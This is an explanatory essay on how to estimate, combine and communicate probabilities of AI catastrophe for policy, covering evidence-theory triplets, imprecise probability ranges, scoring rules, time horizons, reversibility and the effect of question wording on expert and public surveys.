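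People who want more government preparation can also argue for it without giving a probability. LawAI, a legal research group, argues for keeping options open because there is a "real possibility" of transformative AI within ten years and its effects are deeply uncertain. This avoids false precision, but "real possibility" is about as vague as the "serious possibility" in Sherman Kent's report on Yugoslavia.

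### The position in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor republished the essay in AI as Normal Technology in 2026 under the title *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They had not changed their minds, and they call the newer estimates no more rigorous than the old ones. In a new preface, they write that they don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone and that quantitative forecasts are generally good. Narayanan also advises the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel.

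A follow-up from AI as Normal Technology, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, concedes that governments invest far too little in protection against catastrophes, and it accepts expected-value calculations for biological risks. It cites a 2019 report that put the cost of adequate pandemic preparation at $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. It still rejects expected-value calculations for extinction by AI.

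Their view of government action has also become less all-or-nothing. In their 2026 Knight Institute essay, they call for stronger justification when a measure is precautionary, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The responsibility test makes sense for misuse, where a criminal does the damage with somebody else's model, but it gives developers much less protection from restrictions if they lose control of their own system.

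### Inaccurate, uncheckable or not binding

Arguments about probabilities of AI catastrophe often conflate claims that need different evidence. One is that the probabilities are inaccurate, and to show this a critic needs some idea of the right answer. The gap between superforecasters' and AI experts' estimates suggests that at least one group is far off, but it doesn't show which.

Nobody can check probabilities of AI catastrophe, but an unchecked guess of 3% may still be a good one. As a partial remedy, Hickman suggests tracking who correctly answers nearer-term questions about AI, and trusting people less if AI progress keeps surprising them.

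The legitimacy argument concerns whether a government has the authority to impose rules on people because of these estimates. Even an accurate estimate might not justify a ban if the forecaster refused to explain it, while a rough guess might be enough for a minor precaution that most people would accept anyway. The argument is therefore strongest against a burdensome restriction that rests on a probability alone, and much weaker when a government can point to what a particular model did in a test.

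## The case for ranges and explicit ignorance

A single percentage doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. An expert who spends an afternoon reading about AI and power grids might put the chance of a major AI-caused blackout by 2030 at 10%, and might still say 10% after a year of research that turns up both alarming and reassuring test results. The economist John Maynard Keynes pointed out in 1921 that new evidence can leave a probability unchanged and still give it a firmer basis, which he called an increase in "weight".

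The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives a reply from people who prefer single numbers, who say the weight of evidence behind an estimate already shows in how far new evidence would move it. Forecasters rarely report how far their estimates would move, though, and people who favour ranges want forecasters to show how much they know in the forecast itself.

### Belief and Plausibility

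Lohn's May 2026 brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, does this with evidence theory. Imagine a six-sided die with three sides that nobody has seen. Of the other three, one has a star and two are blank. Lohn gives three reasonable answers to slightly different questions about rolling a star:

| Measure | Reasoning | Answer |
|---|---|---|
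| Belief | One side in six definitely has a star | 1/6 (17%) |
| Probability | One of the three visible sides has a star | 1/3 (33%) |
| Plausibility | Four sides in six have a star or might have one | 4/6 (67%) |

The gap between Belief and Plausibility is due to ignorance. If someone looks at the hidden sides, all three measures become the same number.

Belief in a claim and Belief in its opposite needn't add up to 100%. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder, Belief in Mustard's guilt is 80%, but Belief in his innocence is zero, because an unreliable witness might still have accused the right man.

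Lohn suggests recording an expert's view as a triplet: the evidence for a catastrophe (C), the evidence against it (N) and ignorance (I), which add up to one. The die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, Plausibility is 1 − N, and Lohn calculates probability from the evidence alone:

p = C / (C + N)

This formula gives a probability of 0.25 for both [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. An expert with the first triplet has all the relevant evidence, and most of it is against a catastrophe. An expert with the second knows almost nothing, so Belief is 0.1% and Plausibility is 99.7%. A government might want to pay for safeguards in the first case and for research in the second.

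Lohn also shows that the sceptical and concerned groups, whose probabilities differed 250-fold, could have had the same Belief in catastrophe and disagreed only about the evidence against it. Nobody asked them about this, so it is only a mathematical possibility.

The formula is questionable because it assumes that the unknown evidence would resemble the known evidence. Splitting the ignorance evenly would instead give the die a 42% chance of a star, and the second triplet a probability of 49.9% rather than 25%. The formula also assigns a probability of 100% to [0.15, 0, 0.85], which means weak evidence for a catastrophe and none against. Triplets are useful for showing how much an expert knows, but this formula is a poor way to convert them into probabilities.

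### Combining two experts

Suppose expert A is 15% confident in a catastrophe and expert B is 20% confident. An analyst who wants to combine their views must first decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean.

If the remainder is ignorance, neither expert has any evidence against a catastrophe, so Plausibility is 1. Multiplying the two experts' remainders gives the weight that stays uncommitted, 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. Belief is therefore 1 − 0.68 = 0.32, higher than either expert's own figure.

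If the remainder is evidence against a catastrophe, the experts partly contradict each other:

- Both for: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03
- Both against: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68
- Conflict: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so Belief is 0.03 / 0.71 = 0.042. Plausibility is also 0.042, because no ignorance remains. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which leaves Belief at 0.03 and raises Plausibility to 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32.

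An analyst might also consider each expert only 30% reliable and treat the other 70% as ignorance. Expert A's triplet then becomes [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and expert B's becomes [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. The results for all these cases are:

| Meaning of the remainder | Method | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either rule | 0.32 | 1 |
| Evidence against | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Evidence against | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
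| Mostly ignorance | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Mostly ignorance | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| Mostly ignorance | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

The figure of 0.042 is surprising because it is far below both experts' estimates of 15% and 20%. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer if both experts started from 50% and each lowered their estimate because of independent evidence. But if they both started from one in a thousand and independent evidence raised their estimates to 15% and 20%, the combined probability would be about 98%.

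Dempster's rule suits AI experts badly because few of them start from 50% and many read the same papers. Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling for experts who interpret the same evidence differently. With two equally weighted experts, this means taking the geometric mean of each entry in their triplets and rescaling the results to add up to one.

### Objections to Belief and Plausibility

Lohn acknowledges that having several methods with "strange and varied outcomes" is an important shortcoming. In the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh's best-known example, one doctor gives a patient a 99% chance of meningitis and a 1% chance of a brain tumour, while another gives a 99% chance of concussion and a 1% chance of a tumour. Combining their opinions with Dempster's rule makes the tumour certain, because it is the only diagnosis that both doctors consider possible.

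Lohn also concedes that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts to quantify the unknowable, so officials should be as sceptical of them as of probabilities. They may also be less accurate, since analysts have had more practice with probabilities. Lohn's main aim is clearer communication. Officials would still ask for a probability, but they would also ask how strong the evidence for the catastrophe is and how strong the evidence against it is.

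Asking those questions does little harm, but calculating with the answers is riskier. Lohn quotes Judea Pearl, a leading critic of evidence theory, as saying that Belief and Plausibility "offer a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". In the next sentence of the source, *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990), Pearl says that the available methods for turning this evidence into decisions cannot use that richness.

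Pearl's main objection is that Belief measures how likely the evidence is to prove a claim, while people usually want to know how likely the claim is to be true. For example, an engineer repairing a circuit wants to know the chance that a component is faulty, not the chance that the evidence rules out every other explanation.

Pearl illustrates the consequences with a puzzle about three prisoners. A court has found one of them guilty, and each has a 1/3 chance of being that one. The first prisoner asks the jailer to name one of the other two who is innocent. If the first prisoner is guilty, the jailer could name either, and nobody knows how the jailer would choose. After the answer, the first prisoner's chance of being guilty could be anywhere from 0 to 1/2. But Dempster's rule puts both Belief and Plausibility at exactly 1/2, even though nobody has learned how the jailer chooses. It does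 so whichever name the jailer gives, so a prisoner who acted on Belief might try to escape after either answer.

The problem would remain even with a different combination rule. In another of Pearl's examples, Peter tosses a coin to guess whether Mary's sandwich is ham or turkey, and Paul wins $1,000 if Peter is right. Belief that Paul will win is zero, since neither result of the toss proves that he will. Once Paul learns what is in the sandwich, Belief rises to 50%, whether the filling is ham or turkey. Paul could therefore raise his Belief by asking about the sandwich, although his real chance of winning is 50% throughout.

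Pearl concludes that the gap between Plausibility and Belief, which Lohn uses to measure ignorance, doesn't measure it reliably. Pearl still sees a role for evidence theory in summarising evidence before someone converts it into probabilities, and Lohn's two extra questions could help with the summarising.

### Sets of probabilities

Another approach, imprecise probability, uses a set of ordinary probabilities instead of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee in which each member has a definite opinion. If the members' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe run from 1% to 10%, the committee holds only what all members accept, for example that the chance is at least 1%.

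Defenders of ranges often start with Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red marbles and 60 others that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for each colour can justify both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the opposite. With a set of probabilities, red has a probability of exactly 1/3 and blue has a range from 0 to 2/3, and both choices avoid the unknown proportion. Critics answer that some experiments find this pattern less common than is usually assumed, and that people who show it may just suspect a trick.

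A range of probabilities also lets someone suspend judgement. The philosopher Adam Elga imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste from a bag. It is hard to say what probability to give to the next object being toothpaste. Someone with a range can decline both sides of a bet, whereas someone with a single probability must find at least one side acceptable.

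Ranges can also arise from precise numbers. Suppose a catastrophe requires two events, one with a 60% chance and the other with a 70% chance, and nobody knows how they are related. The chance of both is between 30% and 60%. Multiplying to get 42% would assume the events are independent.

Elga nevertheless thinks that probabilities should be precise. Someone might be offered two bets on a coin of unknown bias. One loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the other does the reverse. Each has an expected value between −$10 and $15, so someone who uses a probability range might refuse both, although taking both guarantees a $5 profit. Other philosophers found a decision rule for ranges that forbids refusing both bets, and Elga has acknowledged this. The example is still a good reason to consider safeguards together, since two that look doubtful separately may each work where the other fails.

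New information can also widen a range, which philosophers call dilation. The first prisoner's chance of being guilty is exactly 1/3 before the jailer answers and somewhere from 0 to 1/2 afterwards, whichever name the jailer gives. Critics find it odd that either answer should leave you less certain. Defenders reply that each member of the committee has a view on how the jailer chooses, so the answer usually gives them a reason to change their estimate.

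Another problem is that someone who starts with a range of 0% to 100% can't learn from ordinary evidence, because the committee's members will still hold every possible opinion between them afterwards. If someone starts with a narrower range of 0.1% to 10%, evidence that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't will move the range to about 1% to 53%. But they had to rule out the extremes before they saw the evidence, and they may struggle to explain why they chose 0.1% instead of 0.05%. The encyclopedia's practical answer is that a model of belief should be only as detailed as its purpose requires.

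### Checking and rewarding ranges

Höltgen (2026) explains in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that ranges are calibrated only if the number of events that happen lies between the sum of the lower ends and the sum of the upper ends. If a forecaster gives a range of 1% to 10% for each of 200 possible AI incidents, between 2 and 20 of them should happen. As with single probabilities, one event isn't enough for this test, since neither 0 nor 1 lies between 0.01 and 0.1.

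A forecaster who always answers "0% to 100%" will always count as calibrated. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) therefore defines a stricter standard, sharp calibration, for methods that update a set of probabilities on new evidence. A method is sharply calibrated if it is calibrated and no other calibrated method gives narrower sets.

Rewarding honest ranges is harder. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) prove in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* that no fixed scoring rule can always make an honest range the best answer. Suppose a forecaster's honest range is 10% to 30%. The rule must give that range at least as good an expected score as any other answer, whichever probability in the range is right. So if 20% is right, the range must do at least as well as the answer "20%". But the rule must also reward a forecaster who is sure of 20% for saying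 so, which means "20%" must do strictly better than the range. No rule can meet both requirements.

Scorers can avoid the problem by converting each range into a single number, as *Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities* (2013) does for a medical expert system. But if they use midpoints, "10% to 30%" and "19% to 21%" get the same score, so forecasters have no reason to report the width honestly.

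Singh and colleagues get around their own result by involving the decision-maker who will use the forecast. The decision-maker pays the forecaster a fee plus a share of whatever the decision earns. After receiving the range, the decision-maker picks a random point in it and acts on that probability. A range of 10% to 30% becomes 15% if the point is a quarter of the way up, or 25% if it is three quarters of the way up.

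A forecaster could simply report 15% if they knew the point in advance. But if they know only that any point may come up, they do best to report both ends of the range honestly, because moving either end could lead to a worse decision and a smaller payment.

This works only if forecasters are willing to weigh their own uncertainty as the decision-maker does. The decision must also have many possible answers, as a decision about how much to spend does. If the only choice is whether to buy one safeguard, forecasts of 1% and 5% may lead to the same action and the same payment. As with bets, nobody could collect a payment after human extinction.

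### Deciding with a range

Suppose an official is considering a $2 billion safeguard that would halve the chance of an AI accident costing $1 trillion. The safeguard pays for itself on average if the probability of the accident is above this break-even point:

$2 billion / (½ × $1 trillion) = 0.4%

If the official puts the probability between 1% and 10%, the safeguard prevents an expected loss of $5 billion to $50 billion. It is worth buying at every probability in that range, so the official doesn't need a more precise estimate. If the range is 0.1% to 10%, the expected loss prevented is $0.5 billion to $50 billion, and whether the safeguard is worth buying depends on where in the range the probability lies.

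The official then needs some further principle. Strat (1990), in *Decision Analysis Using Belief Functions*, says the same of evidence theory, which has no formal procedure for making decisions. To see how the principles differ, suppose there is also a smaller measure that costs $0.2 billion and cuts the chance of the accident by 30%. The table adds the price of each option to the expected loss that remains, in billions of dollars:

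| Option | If the chance is 0.1% | If it is 5.05% (the midpoint) | If it is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1.0 | 50.5 | 100.0 |
| Smaller measure | 0.9 | 35.6 | 70.2 |
| Full safeguard | 2.5 | 27.3 | 52.0 |

Averaging over the range, with equal weight on every probability, gives the figures in the middle column and favours the full safeguard. Different weights can change which option is better. If the range were 0.01% to 1%, equal weight on every probability would give an average of about 0.5%, just above the break-even point, while equal weight on each tenfold step would give about 0.2%, which is below it.

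A worst-case rule compares the options at their most expensive, in the last column, and also favours the full safeguard. The two rules would give different answers if the full safeguard cost $15 billion. Averaging would then favour the smaller measure ($35.6 billion against $40.3 billion), while the worst-case rule would still favour the full safeguard ($65 billion against $70.2 billion). Höltgen sees this freedom to choose a rule as an advantage of ranges, because cautious people can plan for the worse end.

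An official who wants a robust choice looks for an option that beats doing nothing at every probability in the range. Only the smaller measure does, because the full safeguard costs more than it saves if the chance is 0.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor favour robust policies. But if the chance is really 10%, the smaller measure leaves society $18.2 billion worse off on average than the full safeguard.

The result can also depend on what counts as the default. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) describes a test in which a bet is acceptable if its expected gain is at least zero for every probability in the set. Buying the full safeguard fails this test because it loses $1.5 billion on average if the chance is 0.1%. But if the safeguard is already in place, removing it also fails, because that loses $48 billion on average if the chance is 10%. The default stays in place in both cases, so the test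 favours whoever is defending it.

Very wide ranges make these differences extreme. If an official treats the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] as a range from 0.1% to 99.7%, halving the risk is worth anywhere from $0.5 billion to almost $500 billion. Lohn expects that high Plausibility figures may lead to more aggressive policy, but a figure may be high only because nobody has looked for evidence against the danger.

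People with a stake in the decision can exploit this. A company that wants to avoid the $2 billion safeguard only has to lower the bottom of its range from 1% to 0.1%, and a campaigner can raise the top just as easily. An official should therefore ask for the evidence behind whichever end of the range would change the decision, which here means the evidence that the chance could be below 0.4%.

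## How time and reversibility change a rating

An official who puts the chance of an AI accident at 1% also has to say over what period. If it is 1% a year, the chance over a decade is almost 10%, so a safeguard that lasts a decade may be worth nearly ten times as much as it would seem from the yearly figure alone.

A risk register doesn't need separate columns for time and reversibility if it states the period beside the likelihood ("10% by 2030") and counts permanence as part of severity, because a harm that lasts longer is a bigger harm. The invented register row had separate entries for time ("5–10 years") and reversibility ("irreversible"). These are worth having only if they give a decision-maker information that likelihood and severity can't.

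### Converting between horizons

If a catastrophe is equally likely every year, its chance of happening within T years is

1 − (1 − p)^T

where p is the yearly chance. A danger with a 10% chance over five years then has a yearly chance of about 2.1%. The last column shows its band on the likelihood scale of the UK's National Risk Register:

| Horizon | Probability | Band |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.1% | 3 |
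| 5 years | 10% | 4 |
| 25 years | 41% | 5 |

The danger is the same in every row, so a band or percentage can't be interpreted without a time horizon. Multiplying a five-year risk of 10% by five would give 50% for 25 years, which is too high, and multiplying it by eleven would give an impossible 110% for 55 years.

A constant rate suits pumps and valves, which fail about as often one year as the next. It is doubtful for AI, partly because AI systems and their safeguards keep changing. It also treats all the uncertainty as randomness, when most of it comes from lack of knowledge. Suppose there is a 10% chance that today's training methods produce systems that will cause a catastrophe within five years, and a 90% chance that they are harmless. Then the chance over 25 years is also 10%, because five years without a catastrophe would show that the methods were harmless. But if the danger comes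 mainly from systems that nobody has built yet, the 25-year figure could be far above the 41% that a constant rate gives.

Forecasters don't seem to assume a constant rate either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's Wave 9, experts' median estimates for a catastrophe with rapid AI progress were 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, which implies a yearly rate about half as high after 2050 as before. The formula is still a useful check. Someone who gives 10% by 2031 and 10% by 2051 should be able to explain why the twenty years in between add no risk.

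### The date of a capability and the date of a harm

Most published AI timelines are about what AI will be able to do. Suppose an assessor gives a 30% chance that AI systems able to run a major cyberattack alone will exist by 2035 and, if they do, a 10% chance that such an attack follows within five years. The chance of such an attack by 2040 is then only about 3%, plus some additional chance from systems that arrive after 2035.

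A danger can arrive long after the technology that makes it possible. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for the research group AI Impacts. It asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which is feasible once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would be dramatically faster two years after that point, and an 80% chance 30 years after it. A danger that depends on faster progress could therefore arrive decades later than the machines.

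Harm can also come before the official date. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel counts artificial general intelligence (AGI) as having arrived only when most of its members agree that a commercially available system meets its definition. A company could use such a system internally, and have an accident with it, before selling it.

### Two wordings, decades apart

Grace and colleagues asked another group of respondents about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. They told both groups to consider only what would be feasible and to ignore whether anyone would adopt it. These are the years by which respondents collectively gave each milestone a 50% chance:

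| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. Grace and colleagues don't know why respondents gave later dates for occupations than for tasks. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate may have pushed their answers later.

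The question format also affected the forecasts. Some respondents gave the number of years until the machines had a 50% chance of existing, and their combined answer was 17 years. Others gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers implied 34 years.

The forecast date for automating every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The choice between "task" and "occupation" changed the date by five times as much. An entry such as "full automation: 20 years" is therefore close to useless unless the register also defines "full automation".

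People can also agree about what AI will score on tests and still disagree about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the example of Eli Lifland, a forecaster whose median date for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued for timelines of several decades. A crucial difference between them is that Erdil thinks test scores are a poorer guide to real progress than Lifland does.

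### What a median date leaves out

The panel's Wave 8 survey, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, defined AGI as a system that outperforms a very good professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

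A reader who sees only "2050" may think that experts consider AGI as likely as not by then. But the date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by 80% gives the chances without that assumption, though only approximately, because the figures are medians from separate questions:

| By | Chance of AGI | Yearly rate since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 20% | 1.7% |
| 2050 | 40% | 2.6% |
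| 2065 | 60% | 2.7% |
| 2100 | 80% | 2.0% |

The chance that AGI has arrived reaches 50% only in the late 2050s, but for many decisions the earlier dates matter more than this median. If a government needs ten years to secure its power grid against AI-enabled attacks and starts in 2029, there is a 20% chance that AGI arrives before it finishes.

Despite the title, Wave 8 doesn't show how far these dates have moved. The question the Institute repeated from summer 2025 was about the size of AI's impact by 2040, on a ten-level scale devised by Nate Silver. Level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity, and level 9 is comparable to agriculture. The average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Averaging levels is as questionable here as in the Delphi study, but the experts' most likely levels also rose, with the share choosing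 level 8 going from 38% to 53%. The experts may expect powerful AI sooner, or expect it to matter more once it exists.

Forecasts can also go out of date quickly. Wave 8 asked about the longest software tasks, measured in human expert time, that AI can complete with 80% reliability. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. A timeline of "5–10 years" should therefore include the date it was written.

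### Forecasters who want to be right soon

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability that AI will cause a major blackout before 2030. If the blackout happens next month, the forecaster gets credit then. If it never happens, nobody can confirm that until 2030. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) shows that this gives impatient forecasters a reason to exaggerate, even under a scoring rule that would otherwise reward honesty.

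With the Brier score, the best report for such a forecaster is

(q + er) / (1 + er)

where q is the forecaster's real probability, e is the chance that the event happens early, and r is the extra weight on an early score. Take someone who believes the chance is 10%, half of it early, and who values an early score twice as much as a late one (r = 1). The best report is (0.10 + 0.05) / (1 + 0.05), or about 14%.

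To see whether people do this, Hoga and Lehmann analysed forecasts on the site Metaculus. They compared 775 events with a fixed date, such as an election result, with 798 that could happen at any time before a deadline, such as a president dissolving parliament. The study covered 202 active forecasters. These are the average forecasts that its fitted equation gives for events of each frequency:

| Share of events that happened | Forecast for a fixed date | Forecast for any time before a deadline |
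|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.1% | 15.1% |
| 30% | 32.9% | 36.4% |
| 70% | 70.4% | 79.1% |

The gap remained when Hoga and Lehmann balanced the topics and compared each forecaster's answers only with one another. They can't fully exclude some other bias about open-ended events. But on a small set of questions that asked whether something would *not* happen, forecasts were too low, which fits their explanation.

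Nearly all forecasts of AI catastrophe concern events that could happen at any time. At low probabilities the measured effect is only about one percentage point, tiny compared with the 250-fold gap between sceptics and people worried about AI. But it pushes everyone's forecasts in the same direction, so averaging won't remove it. Hoga and Lehmann expect it to grow with the forecast horizon, and half of the forecasts they studied covered less than four months. For human extinction, the incentive is instead to give low numbers, because only people who gave them could ever collect a reward.

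Their preferred remedy is to ask whether the event will have happened by a fixed date, such as January 1, 2031, and to score everyone on that day. Asking about several dates would also give a rough probability distribution, which a single median does not.

### Reversibility as part of severity

Human rights assessors count permanence as part of severity. In its Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, the United Nations asks companies to judge severity by scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it affects) and "irremediable character". Its later guide, *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), defines irremediability as any limit on restoring people to a situation at least equivalent to the one they were in before.

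Money counts as a remedy only as far as it restores the people harmed to their earlier position. If an AI system wrongly stops a family's housing benefit, paying the missing amount a week later may put everything right, but not if the landlord has already evicted them.

The Guiding Principles also use reversibility to decide which harms a company should address first. When it can't address them all at once, it should start with those that are most severe or that delay would make irremediable. A severity rating doesn't show the effect of delay. Of two harms that are equally severe now, one may become permanent next week while the other will be just as easy to repair next year.

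The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, applies these ideas to AI in its voluntary guidance for assessing AI systems, *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026). Assessors consider scale, scope, reversibility and probability for each harm and each affected group. Scope covers the harm's time frame, including effects that build up and reach people in future. Assessors judge reversibility by the effort needed to restore people to their position before the harm, which can differ between groups. An error that a wealthy customer corrects with a phone call might take a recent immigrant months to fix.

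HUDERIA deals more carefully with how long a harm lasts than with when it might happen. Its instructions for estimating probability don't include setting a time horizon. Assessors can also choose whether to combine the four variables with a formula, a matrix or a set of rules, so two teams could agree on every variable and still produce different ratings.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead uses a yes-or-no test. The company closely tracks a dangerous capability only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that the severe harm is "instantaneous or irremediable". This means that people would feel the harm immediately or have no feasible way to remedy it. A cyberattack that shut every bank for a week could pass because its effects would be immediate, even if the banks recovered completely. A gradual loss of trust in elections might fail because people could take countermeasures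 all along, however costly they were. The result therefore doesn't establish how lasting a harm would be or how easily people could repair it.

### The value of waiting

Economists have a more exact account of why reversibility matters. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studies decisions such as whether to develop wild land. A government that preserves the land can still develop it later, but one that develops it can't bring the wilderness back. If the government will learn more about what the land is worth, preserving it has an extra value, because the government can use what it learns only if the land is still undeveloped.

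Suppose a government must decide whether a company may publish the weights of a powerful AI model, the files needed to run it. Nobody can recall the weights once people have copied them. Publication brings $10 billion in benefits in each of two periods. The model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, in which case publishing it in either period leads to $80 billion of damage in the second.

Publishing now is worth 10 + 10 − (0.2 × 80) = $4 billion on average. If the government waits and learns nothing, publishing later would be worth 10 − 16 = −$6 billion, so it would never publish, and waiting is worth nothing. But if it learns before the second period whether the model is dangerous, it can publish only a safe one, and waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = $8 billion. The last row shows what would happen if the government could recall a dangerous model at no cost before it did any damage:

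| Situation | Publish now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| No recall, nothing learned | $4 billion | 0 |
| No recall, danger learned in time | $4 billion | $8 billion |
| Free recall, danger learned in time | $18 billion | $8 billion |

The first two rows have the same chance of danger and the same irreversible damage. Their likelihood and severity ratings would be identical, even if severity included irreversibility. The better choice still differs because the government will know more later in only one of them, and that depends on its situation rather than on the harm.

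"Quasi-option value" is the OECD's term for the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. In the example it is $8 billion, the difference between the value of waiting with learning and without it. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) discusses a similar choice that investors face when they can't get their money back out of a project.

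The argument supports limited extra caution. If the government will learn nothing, it should publish whenever the chance of danger is below 25%. That limit falls to about 14% if the government will learn the truth in time, so at a 5% chance it should publish now in either case.

It also depends on learning something by waiting. If there is only an even chance of learning the truth in time, waiting is worth $4 billion, no more than publishing now. Researchers can test a model without publishing it, but some dangers may appear only when millions of people use it. A company could release the model to a few thousand users first, which makes the choice a matter of degree. Some of the standard conclusions then need changing, according to *Information and the concept of option value*.

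The main objection is that delay can cause irreversible losses too. If a rival would use the wait to gain a permanent lead worth more than $4 billion, publishing now becomes the better choice again. A patient who dies before an AI-designed drug arrives also suffers a permanent loss. Safeguards can be irreversible as well. The OECD points out that a policy may require equipment that can't be repurposed if the policy turns out to be unnecessary.

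Permanence alone doesn't settle an argument about AI, because both sides can usually point to a permanent loss. They have to compare how large the losses are and which options remain after each choice. Extinction is the extreme case, since nobody would be left to correct the mistake. A society that waits too long can still change course, although that won't help the people who died in the meantime.

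### Harms that are slow or costly to undo

Most harms can be undone, but at a cost. Suppose the government in the example could recall a dangerous model for $40 billion. Publishing now would then be worth 18 − (0.2 × 40) = $10 billion, more than the $8 billion from waiting. If the recall cost $60 billion, publishing now would be worth only $6 billion. The government should therefore publish in the first case and wait in the second, but a register would list the model as "reversible" in both, since even a $60 billion recall costs less than the damage.

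The speed of a recall matters in the same way. If a recall were free but took three-quarters of the second period, and benefits and damage built up evenly until then, publishing now would be worth $7.5 billion, and waiting would again be slightly better.

Assessors can include a harm's duration in its severity if they measure severity on a ratio scale. An error that cuts 100,000 people off from benefits for a month causes about 8,300 person-years of hardship. If officials take five years to correct it, it causes 500,000, sixty times as much. On a scale of named levels the two errors might get the same rating, and both would count as reversible in a yes/no column.

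The label "irreversible" can also mislead, because an event that can't be undone may do only trivial harm. The owner of a stolen password can't make it secret again, for example, but can change it in a minute. A risk register should therefore state whether "irreversible" describes the event or its consequences.

A change can also become harder to reverse over time. A tax office that hands its work to an AI system could take the work back in the first year, while its former staff are still available. Ten years later, most of them will have retired or forgotten the job, and the office would have to train replacements while people waited for their refunds. Since neither "reversible" nor "irreversible" describes that risk, an assessor could write that the office can reverse the change for $50 million until about 2030, and that doing so later would take several years and cost far more.

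## How far the answer depends on the question

Two groups can give different probabilities because they disagree about AI or because they answered different questions. Stating the time horizon and defining the harm reduces the second problem. But people's answers also change with a question's wording and format, and researchers disagree about how much this affects the estimates given to governments.

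### Percentages and odds

Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates about human extinction by 2100 and asked for percentages. In a follow-up, people from the same sample filled in the X in "1 in X" instead. They also saw ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). These are the median answers:

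| Cause of extinction | As a percentage | As "1 in X", with examples | First divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

For a population of eight billion, the first answer about AI implies 160 million expected deaths and the second about 270.

The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributed. The format could matter because the smallest whole percentage above zero is 1%. Someone who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely has to type a row of zeros to give a lower percentage, but can easily write "1 in a million". *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers may misread "1 in X" and take 1 in 700 for a bigger risk than 1 in 500. It suggests giving a probability in several formats at once.

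The examples may affect answers by showing respondents that tiny probabilities are acceptable. Both medians were within a factor of three of the example about the president, which looks like anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number you have just seen. A percentage scale may also anchor people, towards the range from 1 to 99. So neither 2% nor 1 in 30 million is a reliable measure of what the public believes.

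Separating the two effects would take four groups, one for each combination of format and examples. A reader of the Institute's announcement proposed part of this test. One group would see the rare examples as percentages (0.0003% for lightning), and another would see odds for more common events, such as the 1 in 100 lifetime risk of dying in a car accident.

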